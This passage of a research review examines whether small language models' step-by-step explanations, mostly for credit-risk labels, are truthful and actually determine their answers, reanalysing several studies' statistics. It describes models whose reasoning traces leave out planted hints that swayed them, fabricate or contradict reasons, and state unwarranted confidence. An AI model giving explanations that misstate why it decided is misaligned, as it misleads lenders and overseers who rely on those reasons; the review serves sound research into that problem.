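For Gemma and Phi, the only solution is g = 50 and b = 49. This is the case from the introduction, in which a model labels 99 of the 100 customers good and gets 51 right. Llama's F1 of 76.42% and cost of 41 give g = 47 and b = 26, so it classified 47 good customers and 24 bad ones correctly, 71 in total.

Two of the three models were therefore hardly classifying at all. Gemma labeled almost every customer as having good credit. Its explanation for a particular customer might cite that customer's savings or employment, but a different record would almost certainly have led to the same label.

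### Do wrong labels come with false reasons?

The 2025 study reports that factual errors and logical inconsistencies each had a statistically significant relationship with label accuracy, with every p-value below 0.0001, but its published statistics don't test for such a relationship. If the relationship existed, a lender could treat a false statement in the explanation as a warning that the label was wrong.

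For each model and each class of 50 customers, Yuan and colleagues sorted the cases into four groups, by whether the label was right and whether the explanation was faulty. They then ran a chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts differ from those expected by chance. When the test is used to check whether two yes-or-no properties are related, the statistic equals the number of cases times the square of their correlation. A correlation can't exceed 1, so with 50 cases the statistic can't exceed 50. Eight of the 12 published values are above 50, and the highest is 96.24.

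The p-values suggest that the test checked whether all four groups were the same size, rather than whether the two properties were related. They fit a test with three degrees of freedom, which a test for equal group sizes has, while a test of whether two such properties are related has one. With 50 customers, equal groups would have 12.5 each, and groups of 42, 8, 0 and 0 give a chi-squared statistic of exactly 96.24.

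Testing whether the groups are equal in size doesn't show whether factual errors in a model's explanations are related to whether its labels are right. If a model gets 90% of its labels right and makes factual errors in 20% of its explanations, the groups will be very unequal even if the two are unrelated. In the case with the highest test statistic, the model's 50 labels were either all right or all wrong, so no relationship could be measured.

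The mistake also undermines the study's conclusion that factual errors are a better guide to accuracy than logical inconsistencies are. Factual errors were rarer, which made the groups more unequal and the statistic larger.

#### The counts behind the statistics

These statistics, with the error rates and label counts above, are enough to reconstruct how many labels were wrong with and without a factual error.

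| Model | Wrong labels when the explanation had a factual error | Wrong labels when it had none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 18 (33%) | 23 of 82 (28%) |
| Gemma-2 (2B) | 16 of 24 (67%) | 33 of 76 (43%) |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 36 of 76 (47%) |

These counts reproduce the 2026 paper's correlations between factual errors and wrong labels, which are 0.045 for Llama, 0.199 for Gemma and 0.058 for Phi. They don't reproduce its differences in error risk. The paper reports 8.75, 1.47 and 1.35, but the counts give 5.3, 23.2 and 6.8 percentage points.

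With one degree of freedom and all 100 customers, the statistic has to reach 3.84 for p to fall below 0.05. Gemma's barely does, at about 3.9, while Phi's is about 0.3 and Llama's about 0.2.

Even Gemma's result has a simpler explanation than a link between false reasons and bad judgement. Gemma got every customer in one class right and 49 of the 50 in the other class wrong. Its correlation therefore shows little more than that factual errors were more common for the second class (16 compared with 8). A model that has called a bad customer good may have to misstate more facts to justify that label. Some fields in those records could also be harder to describe.

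The published figures don't show whether Llama's illogical explanations went with worse or better labels, because they fit two sets of counts equally well. In the first, 27 of the 81 labels with an illogical explanation were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 19. In the second, 20 of the 81 were wrong, compared with 9 of the other 19, so labels with illogical explanations were more accurate. For Gemma, about half the labels were wrong in either case.

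It is also unclear which label Gemma and Phi preferred. The 2026 paper defines 1 as good credit, so in the reconstruction they call 99 customers good. But under that definition, the cost formula penalizes rejecting a good customer five times as heavily as accepting a bad one, although the paper describes accepting a bad one as the more serious mistake. The 2025 table also places nearly all the wrong labels among "positive" cases. If 1 stood for bad credit instead, both oddities would disappear, and the two models would have called 99 customers bad. The number of correct labels is the same on either reading.

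Yuan and colleagues suggest using the share of factual errors in an explanation as a measure of confidence in the label. For Llama, the best of the three classifiers, flagging every explanation with a factual error would single out 18 customers and catch 6 of the 29 wrong labels. The explanations for the other 23 wrong labels contained no factual errors.

### Reasons before and after the answer

The idea that false reasons signal wrong answers comes from *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022), which found much stronger evidence for it. Ye and Durrett tested OPT and GPT-3, both with about 175 billion parameters, and two later OpenAI models, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. Each prompt contained solved examples with explanations either before the answer, as in CoT prompting, or after it. Each dataset had 250 test questions.

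Their examples from InstructGPT show both kinds of fault. One question asked how many chapters an artist's best-known manga has. The text linked that manga to the number 24 and a different one to 64, but InstructGPT made the factual error of writing that the first had 64. Another question asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. The model correctly wrote that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, but its answer, "George Atzerodt", was logically inconsistent with those dates.

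In the simplest dataset, every question required two facts. For instance, a text states that Danielle is a student, Mary hangs out with Danielle, Thomas is a plumber, and James hangs out with Thomas. The question is who hangs out with a student. Each answer had one correct justification, so software could check the explanations. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were factually correct and the percentage that supported the answer, first for explanations given before the answer and then for those given after it.

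| Model | Factually correct | Supports the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | 77.2 → 64.0 | 47.2 → 81.2 |
| GPT-3 | 59.2 → 52.4 | 64.8 → 83.2 |
| InstructGPT | 72.8 → 51.6 | 64.8 → 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 91.6 → 83.2 | 85.2 → 96.4 |

All four models gave more consistent but less truthful explanations when they answered first. A model that has already answered "James" can justify that answer only by claiming that Thomas is a student. When InstructGPT answered first, true explanations went with right answers and false ones with wrong answers in 89.6% of cases, compared with 66.5% when it explained first. On harder questions about longer texts, however, InstructGPT's explanations were both less truthful and less consistent when they came after the answer.

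The credit explanations also came after the label, but they show the opposite pattern, with few factual errors and many logical inconsistencies. The task probably explains part of the difference. A credit record usually has some fields that favour the customer and some that don't, so a model can justify a wrong label without inventing anything. This would also explain why false statements in the credit explanations are such a poor sign of wrong labels. In the reconstruction, factual correctness and label correctness agree for 65% of Llama's customers, 59% of Gemma's and 53% of Phi's.

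Model size may matter too. Ye and Durrett also had InstructGPT decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the model gave its label before its explanation, 98.8% of the explanations supported the label. The small models did far worse on the credit task, but they had no solved examples to imitate, and the American Express team faulted an explanation if it had even one illogical point.

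#### Film reviews and a 6B model

One early check does cover a small model that reasoned before it answered. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 50 excerpts from film reviews, half positive and half negative. The prompts included eight solved examples. With a direct prompt, GPT-J classified 25 correctly, the same as guessing. With CoT it classified 32 correctly. The researchers then read the traces:

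| | Right label | Wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning marked correct | 30 | 8 |
| Reasoning marked incorrect | 2 | 10 |

The marking was lenient. A trace passed if it picked out the words that expressed the reviewer's opinion, even if it misread them. For "as visually bland as a dentist's waiting room", GPT-J wrote that "visually bland" had a positive connotation and answered "positive". The researchers counted this as correct reasoning with a wrong label. By the American Express team's standard, it would be a factual error because the trace misstates what the review says. If the other seven traces in that category are similar, GPT-J's reasoning was faulty in 20 of the 50 traces rather than 12.

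In the dentist example, the label follows from the misreading, as you would expect if an early error carries through to the answer. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J sometimes failed at the last step instead. Asked where people keep canned goods, it reasoned that only a cupboard fits, then chose option C, the kitchen, although the cupboard was option D. GPT-J dates from 2021, so its error rate is a poor guide to current models, but the two examples show that wrong labels can come from quite different faults.

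### Telling the models about their errors

If factual errors cause wrong labels, pointing them out might improve the labels. Yuan and colleagues tested this in 2026 on the same 100 customers. After the model's first response, they sent a second prompt in which they listed the factual errors, told the model that these didn't match the record, and asked it to improve both its decision and its reasoning. They didn't mention logical inconsistencies, although these were far more common.

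The list of errors came from one of several sources, of which human experts were the most reliable. The researchers also trained three verifiers, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BART, which are older language models used here to score each reasoning point instead of writing text. In self-review, the small model judged its own explanation, either one point at a time or all at once. Finally, the researchers trained copies of the small models to detect errors and gave their results to the original models. The table shows the published scores converted into correct labels out of 100, using the same reconstruction as before.

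| Source of feedback | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2 (2B) | Phi-3.5 (3.8B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71 | 51 | 51 |
| Human experts | 77 | 54 | 51 |
| Trained verifiers | 75–77 | 55–56 | 51 |
| Trained copy of the model | 74 | 52 | 51 |
| Self-review, point by point | 71 | 52 | 51 |
| Self-review, all at once | 36 | 51 | 59 |

Expert feedback helped Llama most, and its gain of six correct labels closely matches the reconstruction. Six of Llama's wrong labels came with factual errors, five in one class of customer and one in the other. After the feedback, Llama had five more correct labels in the first class and one more in the second. The simplest reading is that it corrected all six and kept the 12 right labels that also came with factual errors. That would be remarkably selective for a 3B model, and the totals could hide other changes that cancelled out. If the reading is right, feedback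 on factual errors can't improve Llama's labels any further, because the other 23 wrong labels had no factual errors in their justifications.

Gemma's smaller gains could be luck. In the reconstruction, 16 of the 24 labels that came with factual errors were wrong. If Gemma had switched three of those 24 labels at random, all three switches would have been improvements 28% of the time. Gemma gave nearly everyone the same label and was wrong about half of them, so almost anything that made it change a few labels had a good chance of helping. That could also explain why Gemma did better with verifiers than with experts, which the study treats as a sign that even inaccurate feedback can lead to correct labels.

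Phi didn't change its score after any point-by-point feedback, even from experts. The study calls this low steerability and notes that it would be useful if the feedback were wrong. Because Phi gives the same answer 99 times out of 100, the unchanged score mostly means that the feedback didn't shift its bias.

The gains are also small compared with the effect of cleaning the data, which raised Llama's accuracy by 15 points on the larger set. The researchers didn't check whether the second explanations were more truthful than the first, so the trial doesn't show that feedback improves the reasoning.

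#### Reviewing everything at once

When Llama reviewed its whole explanation at once, it got only 36 labels right, far worse than guessing. Reversing all its original labels would have left 29 right, so it seems to have switched most of them.

Gemma went from labeling 99 customers good to labeling 13 good. It still got 51 labels right, but its F1 fell from 67.11 to 22.22 because F1 here measures only the "good" class. Phi got 59 labels right, eight more than before, and its F1 rose slightly, from 67.11 to 68.70. But its cost worsened from 49 to 61 because it now labeled five good customers bad, which added 5 points each.

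The researchers also repeated the review over several rounds, and good and bad rounds often alternated. They suggest that models criticise good reasoning too harshly and bad reasoning constructively. But a model that tends to switch its label whenever a prompt asks it to look for mistakes would produce the same pattern without judging the reasoning.

### Why self-review fails

Self-review can work only if the model can recognise a bad reason. Wu, Yuan and colleagues tested this on the 1,872 annotated points. To detect factual errors, they asked a model whether the record implied a given reasoning point. To detect logical inconsistencies, they asked whether the point implied the label. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, before and after training on annotated points. They didn't train GPT-4o.

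| Model | Factual errors | Logical inconsistencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 → 0.85 | 0.49 → 0.97 |
| Gemma-2 (2B) | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.39 → 0.97 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.39 → 0.98 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.77 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.99 |
| GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Without training, Llama detected neither kind of fault better than chance, so it is unsurprising that reviewing its own points left its score at 71. Even GPT-4o was close to chance on logical inconsistencies, but the wording of the question may partly explain this. Six years in the same job supports approving a loan but doesn't *imply* that the lender should approve it, so a careful reader would answer "no" about many good reasons.

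Untrained models also tended to accept faulty reasoning more readily when it came from themselves or from a model in the same family, and training reduced this bias. The researchers left the Llama models out of this comparison because those models detected so little faulty reasoning.

To train verifiers that score this high, somebody first has to annotate the points. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Learning to Improve Detection of Factual and Causal Errors*, reduced this work by training a verifier partly on unannotated explanations, using its own most confident judgements as labels. This worked better than training on the annotated explanations alone. The trained verifiers may also depend on familiar phrasing. In the 2026 study, RoBERTa ranked Gemma's factual errors perfectly, possibly because Gemma kept making the same few mistakes about different customers.

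### Sounding sure when wrong

A loan officer who doesn't check an explanation against the record may rely on how confident it sounds. Tests on other tasks suggest that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in small models, though the credit studies didn't measure this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when a prompt simply asks for confidence as a percentage, instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

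A model's confident wording is no more reliable than its numerical confidence ratings. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compared strong and hedged answers to exam questions and found that two Llama-3.1 models were about equally accurate with both. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but about 15% of those answers were still wrong.

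Some models state their confidence more accurately. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 88% and rose clearly with accuracy, especially in models trained to reason. On some questions the models were underconfident, stating 80.5% confidence when their chance of being right was 92.0%.

Overconfident models may still contain useful information about their errors. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal in models' hidden states that tracked whether an answer was likely to be correct, but this signal was almost unrelated to the one behind the models' stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence in two instruction-tuned models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, and adjusting those components made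 the stated confidence more accurate. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training that rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors made a model less sure of its wrong answers without making it less accurate.

Rescaling the numbers afterwards is easier but less useful. Suppose a lender wants to send the least certain cases to a person. If the model reports 100% for almost everyone, the lender can read 100% as 70%, but those cases will still be tied. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) proves that rescaling doesn't change the trade-off between errors and the share of cases handled automatically if it keeps the cases in the same order.

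Models are also more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answers were presented as the model's own, and presenting them as the user's made the stated confidence more accurate without any retraining. The bias that the American Express team found must have another source, because their prompt didn't tell the models who had written the reasoning.

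## Tests of whether the written steps determine the answer

Reading a trace can reveal false or illogical statements, but not whether the model used them to reach its label. To test that, researchers change the trace or the prompt and run the model again. They may delete a sentence from the trace, replace it with a false one, or cut the trace short. If the label changes, the trace was affecting it. They may also add a hint to the prompt, such as "The branch manager thinks the answer is deny". If the hint changes the label and the steps in the trace support the new label without mentioning the hint, the trace omits a cause of the label.

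Most of these experiments use exam questions, maths problems or short texts. The reasoning comes before the answer in all but one of them, which mixes both orders.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A step is necessary if removing it changes the answer. It is sufficient if the model gives the same answer with that step alone. Suppose a model denies the loan application from the introduction after writing three steps, and a researcher tests each one:

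| Step | Label without this step | Label with only this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The applicant has missed three payments. | approve | deny |
| 2. The applicant has held the same job for six years. | deny | approve |
| 3. The loan costs 250 euros a month before interest. | deny | approve |

Only step 1 is necessary, and only step 1 produces "deny" by itself, so necessity and sufficiency are both 1/3. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) combines the two numbers into one score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency). Here the score is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. It would be 1 if every step were necessary and no step were sufficient alone.

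A score of 0.22 seems low for a trace that names the fact that decided the case. The formula gives higher scores to long calculations in which each step depends on the one before. In classification, one field often outweighs the others, and an accurate explanation of such a decision will score poorly.

The sufficiency test also fails if a step gives the answer away. For example, a model given the step "The lender should therefore refuse" would answer "deny" whatever the other steps contained. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) checks each step in isolation to find and remove such shortcuts.

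### Hints that the trace leaves out

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted-hint method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biases to the prompts, for example by arranging the solved examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their traces contained other reasons and no mention of it.

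Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this kind of test on Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama-3-8B, using science and general-knowledge questions. Each hint was a suggestion from a Stanford professor, a line of metadata or black squares marking one option, and it pointed to an answer the model had not originally chosen. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its trace did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time, for every model, dataset and type of hint.

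A trace that omits the hint may still have affected the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced such traces with three dots, more than 20% of answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. The hint may have shaped the trace, which then shaped the answer. In that case the trace is incomplete, but the model didn't make it up after deciding on an answer.

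They also sampled more traces for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma mentioned the hint was close to 90%, which they take as further evidence of incompleteness. But a rate of only 13% per trace would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.87^16 is about 0.89. Someone who reads a single explanation of a loan decision could easily miss the real cause. Extra samples made little difference for the metadata and black-squares hints.

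Models trained to reason seem to mention hints more often. Young tested 12 of them, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on 498 exam questions. Depending on the model, 39.7% to 89.9% of traces acknowledged the hint. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Three automatic classifiers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases, so the result also depends on how researchers measure it. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking traces but in only 28.6% of their final replies, which may be all that a user sees.

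### Shortened and corrupted traces

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a 175-billion-parameter model's traces short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another experiment, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. The trace's effect on the answer varied widely across eight multiple-choice tests. The trace changed fewer than 10% of answers on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% on algebra problems.

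How much the traces influenced the answers had little to do with whether CoT improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the traces influenced the answers more than on any other test except algebra, but CoT raised accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, CoT lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, even though the traces influenced the answers more than on four tests where accuracy rose.

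Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole traces with dots. This brought no gain in accuracy, so the benefit of CoT doesn't come just from the extra computation. Rewording the traces made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that their content mattered rather than a hidden signal in the phrasing.

#### The effect of model size

Lanham and colleagues measured how often models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters gave the same answer with and without CoT. The 13B model changed its answer more often than the 175B model on seven of the eight tests, and more often than any other model on six. The researchers suggest that larger models can often get the answer without reasoning, while smaller ones can't make use of it.

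Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with open models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They found a similar pattern, but with turning points at other sizes, such as 1 billion parameters for the Pythia family. They also found that weak models often keep the same answer because they are biased toward a particular letter. A model that always picks A will never change its answer, whatever its trace contains. Gemma-2 and Phi-3.5 would have the same problem on the German credit records.

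To correct for models' tendency to stick to the same answer letter, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and divided the original measure by how often the model chose the same letter again. After the correction, small models no longer looked especially unfaithful. But the corrected measure closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74), partly because of how it is calculated. A capable model changes its letter when the right option moves, which makes the divisor small and the score high. Neither version of the measure is a reliable way to rank small models.

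In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used another method and found a different trend. They changed the numbers in individual steps of maths solutions and measured how much the model's confidence in its final answer shifted. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps also corrupted, then averaged the two effects. Steps with almost no effect were generally less common in larger models. For a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, only 6.4% of the steps in competition problems had an average effect above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

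### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 large models and six small ones on tasks that included two of the datasets described earlier, SST-2 film reviews and AG News topics. Each model reasoned step by step and gave a label. The researchers then asked for the label again with each sentence of the reasoning deleted in turn, and then with each sentence shown alone. The table gives the percentage of steps that were necessary and the percentage that were sufficient. For o4-mini on AG News, it gives the range that the paper reports for five of its six tasks.

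| Model | SST-2, necessity | SST-2, sufficiency | AG News, necessity | AG News, sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six models of 0.8–8B, average | 8 | 76 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 3.5 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 2.4 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 83.1 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 84.0 | 20.0 |
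| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 74–88 | 2 or less |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it neither improves accuracy nor contains many necessary steps. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences about a review that contained the words "very, very slow". It answered "negative" when they removed any one of the sentences, and also when they showed it only one of them, no matter which.

On film reviews, deleting a sentence from the small models' reasoning changed the label only 8% of the time. This rate, called necessity, was 55% on GSM8K maths problems, where sufficiency was 14%. The models evidently relied on their steps much more for arithmetic than for sentiment. But these figures are averages over six models with 100 examples each, so they can't show whether a 0.8B model differs from an 8B one.

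#### Models trained to reason

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps. Their evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, partly because it is unclear which models belong in which group. The two DeepSeek-R1 models are distilled versions trained on R1's solutions, without reinforcement learning of their own. GPT-OSS-120B, which Young lists as trained by reinforcement learning, had a necessity of 0.3% on film reviews. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and Basu and Chakraborty inferred the absence of reinforcement learning from the model's behaviour, which makes their argument circular.

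A more serious problem is that most of o4-mini's replies to the sufficiency prompt were probably empty or unreadable. The prompt contained the whole film review as well as the single sentence, yet o4-mini repeated its earlier label only 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match it about half the time, and a model that can classify reviews is very unlikely to reverse nearly all its labels. The formula counts any reply that doesn't match the original label as a change, so unreadable replies would inflate necessity as well. The R1 models also fall below 50% on the sufficiency test, which suggests a milder form of the same problem.

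Basu and Chakraborty caught one such error in their AG News software, which had been picking up stray topic words from Claude's reasoning. Fixing it raised Claude's accuracy from 27% to 86% and cut its necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had 36% accuracy and 76% necessity after the fix. They attribute this to the model reaching wrong conclusions, but Gemma-3-4B had a macro-F1 above 74 on the same dataset in Guo and colleagues' tests. The findings of decorative reasoning are more reliable, because a model can be recorded as repeating its earlier label 98% of the time only if the software can read its replies.

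### Contradictory reasons without a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints or editing traces. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and had models reason before answering yes or no.

One pair of questions compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and often incorrectly answered no again.

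Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of the two versions of a question. They counted the pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini (size undisclosed) had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, 13.5%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The study provides little evidence about small open models.

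Another possible explanation is that the order of the names affects which facts a model recalls. The trace could then accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer. This may apply to many of the pairs in which a model changed its facts, for instance by giving a film two different release dates. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model kept its facts and changed only its argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the bias in the models' hidden states before the reasoning began.

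Contradictions would be harder to spot in loan decisions. A model might answer yes to both "Is this applicant a good risk?" and "Is this applicant a bad risk?", citing the applicant's steady job the first time and missed payments the second. Both cited facts would be true, so a reader would have to compare the two answers to notice the contradiction.

#### Predicting labels from explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested model explanations on real tabular data, including income, bank marketing and heart disease records. One model labelled a row and explained its label. A second model saw that row and its label, then predicted the first model's label for another row that differed in at most two fields. It made this prediction with and without the explanation. If the explanation gives the first model's real criteria, it should improve the prediction.

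Explanations reduced prediction errors by 11% to 36.5%, depending on which of 18 models wrote them. Explanations from the smallest models were misleading most often. Of Qwen3-0.6B's explanations, 15.1% led all five predicting models to the wrong label, compared with 7.4% of Qwen3-32B's. The figures were 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B.

Most of this benefit didn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. The three largest Gemma models' own explanations removed 35.0% of the errors, compared with 33.2% for explanations by unrelated models that had given the same label. The order of label and explanation also varied at random, so the results don't show the effect of reasoning before the label.

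### When an unchanged answer proves little

A label may stay the same after a step is deleted because another step gives the same information. Suppose the loan trace had a fourth sentence, "The applicant's payment record is poor." Deleting either this sentence or step 1 would leave the other in place, so the model would answer "deny" both times. Necessity would be zero, even if the missed payments were the only reason for the decision.

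Basu and Chakraborty argue that such redundancy can't explain GPT-5.4's result. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. But that bound actually implies at most 1,000 routes, so there could be far fewer. The loan example shows that two are enough to bring necessity down to zero.

The input may also be so easy that the model doesn't need the trace. In both of Basu and Chakraborty's tests, the prompt still contains the review, and a model can classify "very, very slow" as negative without any reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models already strongly favour an answer, they mostly give that answer with or without CoT.

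In Basu and Chakraborty's experiment with artificial texts, more of the models' steps were necessary when a text contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, than when it contained one clear cue. The share of necessary steps rose from 3% to 35% for Claude, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. A loan application with three missed payments and six years in the same job also contains conflicting cues, so results from film reviews may underestimate how much the steps matter for loans.

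A step can be true even if it has no effect on the label. For example, the model may correctly write "The applicant has missed three payments" but take the missed payments into account directly from the row. Changing that field in the row would be a better test of whether the model used it than deleting the sentence.

### When a false step decides the answer

A trace can also be false and still determine the answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave models the beginning of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem and then an altered version of that beginning, using 100 problems for each type of alteration. One type removed some steps, and another made one sum wrong. The table shows percentage accuracy with the correct beginning, then with the altered one.

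| Model | Steps removed | One false sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3B | 78 → 63 | 80 → 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91 → 91 | 95 → 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 → 89 | 96 → 61 |
| Ministral 8B | 96 → 86 | 98 → 69 |

In one problem, the altered solution contained the false sum 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Its reasoning was still faithful, because the answer followed from the written sum. Larger models detected or avoided such errors more often, and Qwen3-235B lost only 3 points.

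The two columns also show a weakness of deletion tests. Gemma's score didn't drop when steps were missing, which would suggest that it doesn't rely on them, but one false sum lowered its score by 56 points. This is probably because a model can work out a missing step from the question but tends to accept a step that is already there. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that inserting an error generally does more damage than cutting off the end of a trace, and that models often copy a wrong final value.

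False steps lower accuracy only when the model relies on them, as the formula from the introduction shows. If a share q of traces contain a false step, accuracy falls by q(a₁ − a₀), where a₁ is the accuracy after a true trace and a₀ the accuracy after a false one on equally difficult rows. If the model doesn't use its trace, a₁ and a₀ are equal and false statements don't lower accuracy, though they may still mislead a loan officer who reads them. With Gemma's figures of 95% and 39%, a false sum in one trace out of ten would lower accuracy by 5.6 points. The drop could be smaller for a loan application, because the correct value is still in the row and the model may use that instead.

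The models wrote the hand-checked credit explanations after the original labels, so factual errors in the explanations can't have made those labels less accurate. When the reasoning comes first, each false step lowers accuracy more in a model that relies more heavily on its reasoning. Training a small model to follow its own reasoning more closely could therefore make its labels worse unless its reasoning also becomes more accurate.

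## Proposed explanations for fabricated reasoning

Suppose a model reads the loan application from the introduction and writes, "The applicant has never missed a payment, so approve," although the record shows three missed payments. At least five mechanisms could produce that sentence, and each suggests a different way to prevent it.

| Explanation | How the false sentence arises | What should prevent it |
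| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure to answer | The prompt demands reasons, and training has rewarded plausible guesses | Rewarding "I don't know" |
| Missing knowledge | The model doesn't know how this lender weighs the fields, so it falls back on a stock argument | The lender's rule, or labelled examples |
| Errors carried forward | The model misreads a field early on and builds on the mistake | Fewer steps, or more reliable ones |
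| Unfamiliar input | The row is unlike the training text, so the model copies the form of a familiar argument | Training on similar rows |
| Early label | The model leans towards "approve" before it writes anything, and fits the reasons to that label | Correcting the model's bias towards a label |

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. The experiments below used factual questions, maths problems, short statements and artificial puzzles, not loan applications or network records, so their relevance to structured classification is partly inferred.

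### Pressure to answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will sometimes produce false ones, even if its training text contains no errors. The paper proves that, apart from small correction terms, a pretrained model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements in an equal mix of valid and invalid ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

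Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". On a one-point question, a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one earns 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

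A loan prompt adds to the pressure because it gives the model no way to decline to answer, and the instruction to think step by step requires reasons even if the model has none. If this is why models invent reasons, they should invent fewer when they can decline to answer and more when something pushes them to answer.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) provide some support for this in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They asked 14 reasoning models factual questions and told most of them to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. When gpt-oss-20b thought for longer, it gave more wrong answers to short factual questions, and 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B made fewer errors when it thought for longer, but in 88.8% of the cases where it avoided an earlier error, it declined to answer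 rather than answering correctly. In both cases, longer thinking mainly changed how often the model answered. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed no consistent trend.

A model can fabricate an answer even when the prompt allows it to decline. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

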